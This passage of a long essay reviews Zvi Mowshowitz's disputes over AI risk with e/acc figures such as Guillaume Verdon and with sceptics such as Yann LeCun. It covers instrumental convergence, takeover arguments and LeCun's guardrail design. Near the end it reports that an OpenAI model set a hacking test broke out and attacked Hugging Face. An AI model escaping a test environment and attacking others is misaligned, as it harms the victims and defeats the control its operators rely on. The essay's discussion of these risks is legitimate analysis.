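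The comparison fits the doctrine less well. Verdon told Manifold that the name was a response to effective altruism but that he had built the framework from physics. Like many effective altruists, he is willing to choose one quantity and maximise it, and he refuses to give humans special status. One observer called the quarrel "transhumanist infighting", meaning a dispute among people who already expect technology to transform the human species.

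### The binary question and the strategy behind it

Mowshowitz complained that accelerationists kept asking people whether they were for acceleration or were doomers, or increasingly "decels". He thought asking this was strong evidence that someone already held the full accelerationist position. Most of the people they called decels were more enthusiastic about technology than 95 per cent of the public. He cited the investor Vinod Khosla, who had failed to notice that Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and nearly everyone else worried about AI strongly support nuclear power. He also thought the tactic would backfire outside Silicon Valley, because even the milder e/acc positions are deeply unpopular with voters.

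Verdon later explained that he had argued this way because he believed Twitter's algorithm pushed every debate towards two extremes. Whatever his own views on safety and unrestrained acceleration, he decided to argue for the position opposite the prevailing opinion, so that policy would settle somewhere in between. He created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" to do this. A nuanced post took a long time to write and few people read it, while he could send a hundred short ones in a day.

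This is close to the Dial of Progress. Mowshowitz had little direct evidence that Andreessen thought that way, but Verdon has said he acted on a very similar idea. Verdon's account also weakens the case that he accepts human extinction, because posts written to counterbalance an opposing extreme are poor evidence of their author's beliefs. Mowshowitz could hardly have known this in 2023, and Verdon has to accept that some readers will believe what he writes in character.

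### Forbes, and Mowshowitz's own manners

Forbes used voice-matching software to identify Verdon as Jezos. Mowshowitz opened his post by condemning this, though he believed Jezos was promoting policies likely to kill everyone. He thought people were entitled to build a reputation under a pseudonym, and he praised Jezos for owning his views after Forbes exposed him. He had not seen anyone defend the magazine. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also disagreed with Jezos, wrote in *Open Thread 305* that he would avoid linking to Forbes for at least a year. Mike Solana attacked the reporter in Pirate Wires' *thot police forbes has doxed beff* (2023), and said her editors had judged the exposure in the public interest.

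Verdon says he adopted the pseudonym because he felt watched while working on secret projects at Google, and because he wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status. Still, he was becoming influential and ran a company that stood to gain from a boom in AI hardware, which were reasons to name him. Mowshowitz condemned the exposure on principle, without weighing those reasons.

He was less restrained about how his opponents behaved. He accused Solana of gaslighting for describing e/acc as just a funny meme, and compared the movement to "Lawful Stupid", a role-playing game joke about characters who follow a code to absurd lengths. After Jezos debated Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, Mowshowitz published long notes titled *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*. He divided Jezos into three characters, one reasonable, one bold and one caustic, and called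 the caustic one a liar and a troll.

Elsewhere in the notes, Mowshowitz found the reasonable Jezos's picture of the world remarkably close to his own, and credited him with excellent questions that Leahy often could not answer well. He also noted that Jezos clearly said at one point that growth and free energy were not the only things he valued for their own sake. He complained that Jezos would make a modest claim, switch to a much stronger one and then switch back. After the debate, Jezos accused Leahy of calling for violence for saying that society needs enforceable limits on competition. Mowshowitz called the accusation nonsense but thought the remark was a mistake. He concluded that nobody could know which Jezos was the real one, a more cautious judgement than he had made in December.

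Mowshowitz's rudeness doesn't affect his objection to the "acceleration or decel" question, which leaves out his actual position however politely anyone asks it. It does weaken his complaint about civility, and it may have made him less accurate. One reader of the December post observed that Mowshowitz had studied Jezos at length and still missed the claim about zombies, and blamed the tone of the debate. Another, reading the later notes, worried that the same tribal habits were developing among people concerned about AI.

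### The label after 2023

Mowshowitz's December post included a prediction by the writer Alexey Guzey that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz himself expected people to have moved on to a different label within a year. Neither forecast came true. In March 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, released a debate on its cryptocurrency podcast, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), and presented it as e/acc against Buterin's d/acc. The firm released it again in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The name plainly survived, although a debate with the movement's founder is weak evidence of how many people still use it.

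The emphasis had shifted towards power, and the debate covered surveillance, open-source AI and who benefits from it, as well as thermodynamics. In the Manifold interview, Verdon said the greatest danger was a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest. He wanted constitutional protection for machine-generated speech and for owning computing power. Buterin also fears concentrated power, so the two have more in common than the debate's billing suggested. But spreading AI widely doesn't prevent the ruinous competition between obedient AIs that Mowshowitz also fears, and could speed it up.

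Verdon also said his side had won in Washington, at least for now, by balancing opinion so that the government did not over-regulate AI, though he wondered whether opinion was shifting back. His posts may have helped, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of lobbying by AI companies or rivalry with China. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, a title based on national competition rather than thermodynamics. Mowshowitz thought the plan's proposals were much better than its rhetoric. He has objected to the word "race" because officials often use it to mean market share for American chips and models, while the race he fears is to build systems that nobody can control. Verdon's case against a pause now relies on rivalry too. He told Manifold that even if the United States and China agreed to stop, both would continue in secret because the potential gains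 are too large.

Mowshowitz offered to support progress elsewhere in exchange for an honest discussion of AI risk, but the offer failed. In December 2023 he wrote that the response had amounted to a further declaration of internet war, and he put his remaining hopes in Buterin. Nobody could have accepted the offer on behalf of a movement with no membership and several incompatible aims. Verdon also had little reason to compromise, since his strategy depended on holding an extreme position. By 2026 Verdon was saying that it was time for a synthesis and that he wanted to talk to the people he still called doomers. He allowed that some regulation of AI might eventually make sense, but thought every current proposal had the wrong scope and that it was best to have none for now.

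## Yann LeCun and others who are not worried

Andreessen and Verdon resist restraints on AI for reasons that go well beyond AI. Many other people have no broader agenda and just don't expect AI to kill everyone. Mowshowitz has responded to them in his weekly roundup since early 2023. In April 2023 he devoted a separate post to one of them, Yann LeCun, then promised not to write about him again.

### A weekly section for the unworried

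In *AI #2* (March 2023), Mowshowitz pointed readers to a section on "NotKillEveryoneism" takes. The half-joking term means trying to stop AI from killing everyone, as opposed to milder AI safety goals such as keeping chatbots polite. A week later, in *AI #3*, he hoped he had covered most of the classic bad arguments and planned a numbered list of them for reference. By *AI #6*, in April, he was sorting the takes into reasonable and bad ones. In *AI #8*, he announced with relief that he had stopped quoting bad takes every week and offered a bingo card instead.

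The relief was brief, and by the start of June he had a section headed "Other People Are Not Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and another for people who were worried. That week the first section included nine people, among them the AI researchers Jürgen Schmidhuber and Andrew Ng and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. By *AI #27*, at the end of August, he had changed the heading to "Not As Worried", which is fairer to people who see some danger. Both sections were still running in 2026. In *AI #156 Part 2* the heading was back to "Not Worried", and he summarized the entry as "Alas, Jensen Huang". Huang runs Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for training AI.

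Mowshowitz doesn't agree with everyone who shares his worry about AI. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work, put the chance that each new large model kills everyone at about 7 per cent, and would have been similarly cautious about GPT-4. Mowshowitz thought the risk from GPT-4 had been close to zero.

### Some arguments and his replies

Elsewhere in the roundup, Mowshowitz answers people who are unworried because they think current systems only imitate. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gave GPT-4 simple planning problems about stacking blocks, and it solved about 30 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for earlier models. When he replaced the familiar names with unrelated words, it solved 3 per cent, and he concluded that it was mostly matching patterns from its training. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #8* that people also rely on meaningful names, and that he would want to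 see how far human scores fell before taking comfort from the result. He predicted a large fall but had no figures. The sixfold improvement over earlier models may matter more for forecasting the next model than GPT-4's failure on the renamed problems.

In the same issue he complained about people who thought there was a low limit to what AI could ever do but described large effects from the AI they already had. One engineer doubted that the best people in most jobs are more than twice as good as the average, but reported becoming twice as productive with ChatGPT. Others feared propaganda written by GPT-4 but were sure that no superintelligence could fool them. Those last two beliefs don't quite contradict each other, since a person can expect propaganda to work on everybody else, but it is vain to hold both.

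Other people expect practical obstacles to slow everything down. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, recommended a discussion of Geoffrey Hinton's notorious prediction that AI would replace radiologists. Its moral was that grand thinkers ignore the small details of a job, where the value lies. Mowshowitz answered that most of the value lies in large things, such as knowing which patient has which illness, although a tool has to handle the details to deliver it. He wanted to know how long the obstacles would last. Slow adoption by hospitals would in any case do little to delay an AI company that uses its own models to build the next ones.

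Robin Hanson complained on political grounds. After a poll found that Americans supported a pause in AI development, he gave thanks for elites who ignore public opinion. Mowshowitz usually agrees with him about ignoring public demands for regulation, but this time he replied that Hanson was the real doomer, because Hanson was predicting disaster if society followed its normal practices and listened to its voters. The reply is clever, but a poll is not evidence about what AI will do.

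Some critics said that only people who had built large models were qualified to worry about them. Yudkowsky, who had built a small one, asked them for one fact that mattered for alignment and could only be learned by building large models. He got 23 replies and said that only Alyssa Vance's came close to a concrete insight. Vance had learned that developers can retrain a model effectively while changing less than 1 per cent of its parameters, but added that a careful reader could have got this from a published paper. Mowshowitz repeated the request in *AI #6* and invited private answers from anyone bound by confidentiality. He conceded that if hands-on knowledge did matter, he and Yudkowsky should perhaps get some.

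### LeCun against Yudkowsky

LeCun had relevant experience and had held his view for years. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post that LeCun had marked as not really serious, in which he wrote that robots taking over the world would require "many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared this to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to switch it off.

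In April 2023, LeCun told Yudkowsky on Twitter that it was irresponsible to frighten people by describing smarter-than-human AI as a threat to humanity. Mowshowitz had not seen anyone else preserve the conversation, so he copied it out and added a short commentary. LeCun's argument there and in his other posts from the period rests on five claims, and a person could accept some of them without accepting the rest.

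LeCun holds that machines will not want to dominate people unless somebody specifically designs them to. He thinks the whole debate confuses intelligence with dominance, since the smartest humans are not the ones in charge. Mowshowitz answers that almost any goal goes better with more power, so a system can seek power without having an instinct for it. In 2019 LeCun had already debated the claim that a robot told to fetch coffee will protect itself, because it can't fetch coffee if it's dead. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he replies that the urge would disappear once the robot had brought the coffee. That works for an errand with an end, but not for an instruction to make as much money as possible, which is the kind Mowshowitz expects people to give. Mowshowitz responded to the comparison with clever humans in *AI #8*, where he argued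 that an AI need only be more powerful than people, and not by much, to control the future.

LeCun next claims that people will obviously design AI not to take over. In 2019 he said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2023) objected that people are extremely interested in designing AI to hurt other people, and that defence companies were telling Congress to put it in tanks. The objection shows that some of the people designing AI have other aims, although a weapon that obeys its army has not taken over. As a more everyday example, Mowshowitz had reported in *AI #6* that within weeks of GPT-4's release, hobbyists were turning it into agents that chose their own tasks, and that the maker of one was thinking of making it a partner in his venture capital fund. Mowshowitz's main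 reply to LeCun is that good intentions are not enough, because nobody yet knows how to control what a very capable system will pursue.

LeCun also said that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make such systems safe, "and we won't deploy them". Mowshowitz pointed out to a reader that, taken literally, this means there is no risk at all. His roundups from the previous month included two cases that cast doubt on this claim. Meta, LeCun's employer, had let researchers download its new language model, and within 24 hours it was on a file-sharing network. Microsoft had tested an early version of its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, for about a year, and a user had reported its strange behaviour the previous November. Microsoft seems to have missed the warning and launched the chatbot widely. Neither failure did much harm, but LeCun's claim depends on developers noticing problems in time and keeping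 control of their systems.

To show that people can govern superhuman entities, LeCun pointed to corporate law. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense" as a reason not to worry, though he allowed that one could place some hope in AIs keeping to a rule of law. He took up an example from the researcher Daniel Eth, the East India Company, an early corporation that raised armies and came to rule a large share of the world's population. (The British government did take over its Indian territories in 1858, about a century after the conquests began.)

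Yudkowsky disputed the premise that corporations are superhuman in the relevant way. He said that humans scale very poorly, and doubted that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. His example was the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team advised by strong players. A reader replied that chess allows only one move at a time, while most economic work is more like an army, where extra people add strength. Both can be right, because a large company can build far more cars than one person, but its search for a legal loophole is limited by the ability of its best lawyers. Corporate law has therefore been tested often on large, rich entities but never on ones that think much better than any human.

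LeCun also said that a "hard takeoff", in which AI very quickly far surpasses human ability, is utterly impossible. Yudkowsky takes that possibility very seriously, but Mowshowitz's argument does not require it, since obedient AIs competing on their owners' behalf could push people aside over many years. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who had some sympathy with LeCun on the most extreme versions, still put the probability of a takeoff lasting months above 10 per cent.

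### Safety as engineering

That same reader thought Mowshowitz had been unfair. LeCun may have meant that we will see the threat and stop, which is different from claiming there is no threat. If so, he and Mowshowitz disagree about how much warning people will get and how reliably a company like Meta would act on it. A commenter on *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more* had described the 2019 dispute similarly. In the commenter's view, many people agree that AI will need safeguards but think it will be easy to notice when they are needed and to add them, while the people trying to build them expect neither to be easy.

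LeCun's other statements support this reading. He said alignment would be manageable and less difficult than many people claimed, which implies that there is work to do. He compared debating it in 2023 to debating the safety of airliners in 1890, before anyone had a basic design. In his account, engineers build a prototype, try it on a small scale, fix what goes wrong and only then release it widely, at which point governments set standards.

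He also has a design in mind, which he calls objective-driven AI. A language model produces its answer one piece at a time from habits it learned in training. LeCun's system would instead use a model of the world to predict the result of each possible plan, and would choose its plan while running. In simplified form, it picks the plan *a* with the lowest total cost:

cost(a) = T(ŝₐ) + G(ŝₐ)

Here ŝₐ is the situation the system predicts if it follows plan *a*, T measures how far that situation falls short of the task, and G is a penalty for breaking safety rules, or guardrails. The design is appealing because engineers can read and change the rules. The researcher Ivan Vendrov thought that safety work on such a system would resemble work on self-driving cars, where engineers can inspect each component but need enormous amounts of testing to learn how they behave together.

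The design guarantees only that the system will avoid harms that it predicts and its rules penalise. If the world model misses a side effect, or nobody wrote a rule against it, the system will not count that harm against a plan. LeCun answered in 2019 that a competent designer would include a way to add new rules later. Aviation became safe that way, but each crash left most of the world unharmed, so investigators could study it. Mowshowitz fears that the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable AI could leave nobody to learn from it.

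### The charge of bad faith

Mowshowitz wrote that readers must recognise that LeCun was "acting in bad faith and failing to make valid arguments". The complaint about the arguments is mostly fair, at least for that week. LeCun suggested that one learns to avoid false beliefs by doing a PhD and getting papers through peer review, which doesn't answer any concern about AI. He also said that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, believed AI was likely to kill everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reminded him that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called the possibility "not inconceivable".

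LeCun also accused Yudkowsky of scaring teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that a senior employee of Facebook was poorly placed to bring up teenage depression. The warnings do harm some people. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quoted members of an online group for pausing AI who had trouble eating and sleeping. But their distress has no bearing on whether the warnings are true.

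Mowshowitz showed that LeCun argued carelessly, but not that he argued in bad faith, which is a stronger accusation because it means arguing for something other than what one believes. Several readers suspected that LeCun's salary influenced what he said. One guessed that he wrote with Meta's personnel department in mind, and another replied that he could have kept quiet. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* accused him and Andreessen, a Meta board member, of waging an "infowar" for the company. They had no evidence beyond Meta's interests, and LeCun was saying much the same thing in 2016 and 2019, long before the pause letter made the subject urgent for Meta. A more ordinary explanation is that he thought the worry silly and put little effort into answering it.

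Mowshowitz ended the post by promising not to cover LeCun again unless LeCun changed his views substantially or his actions became far more important. When a reader thought this conflicted with his offer to keep updating the post, he explained that the updates would cover only further replies over the next few days. He asked people to call him out if he broke the promise, "which I might". He added LeCun's exchanges with Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark to the post. After that he seems to have held back at first, since LeCun was not among the nine unworried people he listed five weeks later. But LeCun's absence from one list is weak evidence that Mowshowitz kept the promise through the three years of long posts that followed. The promise was also easy to keep technically, because almost anything LeCun did with a new model as head of AI research at Meta could count as important.

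### LeCun since 2023

LeCun held to his position. Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) reported in June that he also expected language models to be a passing fad. Later that year he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of massive lobbying, and Futurism quoted him saying they were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", which is close to Andreessen's story about bootleggers. In March 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called the concentration of power in a few companies' closed systems a much bigger danger than everything else. He wanted companies to publish their models openly, and objected to people who would keep them closed for security reasons.

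Open publication is hard to reconcile with his earlier assurance about deployment, because a company can withdraw a service that turns out to be dangerous but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

LeCun's move from Meta to AMI Labs shows that he still believes in a different technical route. It also undercuts the idea that he was merely protecting Meta, though he now has a commercial interest in language models reaching a dead end. They have not been a fad so far. The strongest systems of 2026 are still built around them, and some now carry out long tasks on their own. This weakens his reassurance as well as his forecast, because the safety he promised depends largely on an architecture that the leading companies did not adopt.

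### Two of his claims in practice

LeCun thought AI would have to be designed to dominate humanity, and in a 2023 post he said it could not destroy humanity, even through negligence, unless it was specifically designed to. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 counts against the general idea that AI does harm only by design. OpenAI had set its model a hacking test, but nobody wanted it to break out and attack another company.

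LeCun's claim may still be true of domination. He could add that this was a language model, not the kind of system he recommends, and that the operators' carelessness was the sort of stupid engineering mistake he had in mind in 2016. But if a leading company makes such mistakes, his assurance that designers will obviously prevent trouble is less convincing.

In 2023 a reader of Mowshowitz's post on LeCun suggested that GPT-4's good grasp of ethics might make it a robust judge of another system's plans. Another reader replied that any kind of mind can know something without acting on it. Mowshowitz took a similar view of the Hugging Face attack, and thought the model would have identified the problem if anyone had asked it.

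LeCun's belief that developers will hold back has some support. In *AI #8*, Mowshowitz celebrated the news that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, after repeatedly hearing that a pause was impossible. The same week, China published draft rules that, if enforced, would have greatly hindered its own language models.

But Mowshowitz says that both had internal reasons, and that OpenAI was concentrating on GPT-4 because it saw more value there. We can learn little from its choice about what a company would do if a danger were hard to see, or took a year to fix while its rivals kept going. The attack on Hugging Face also happened during a test, when a promise not to deploy an unsafe system protects nobody.
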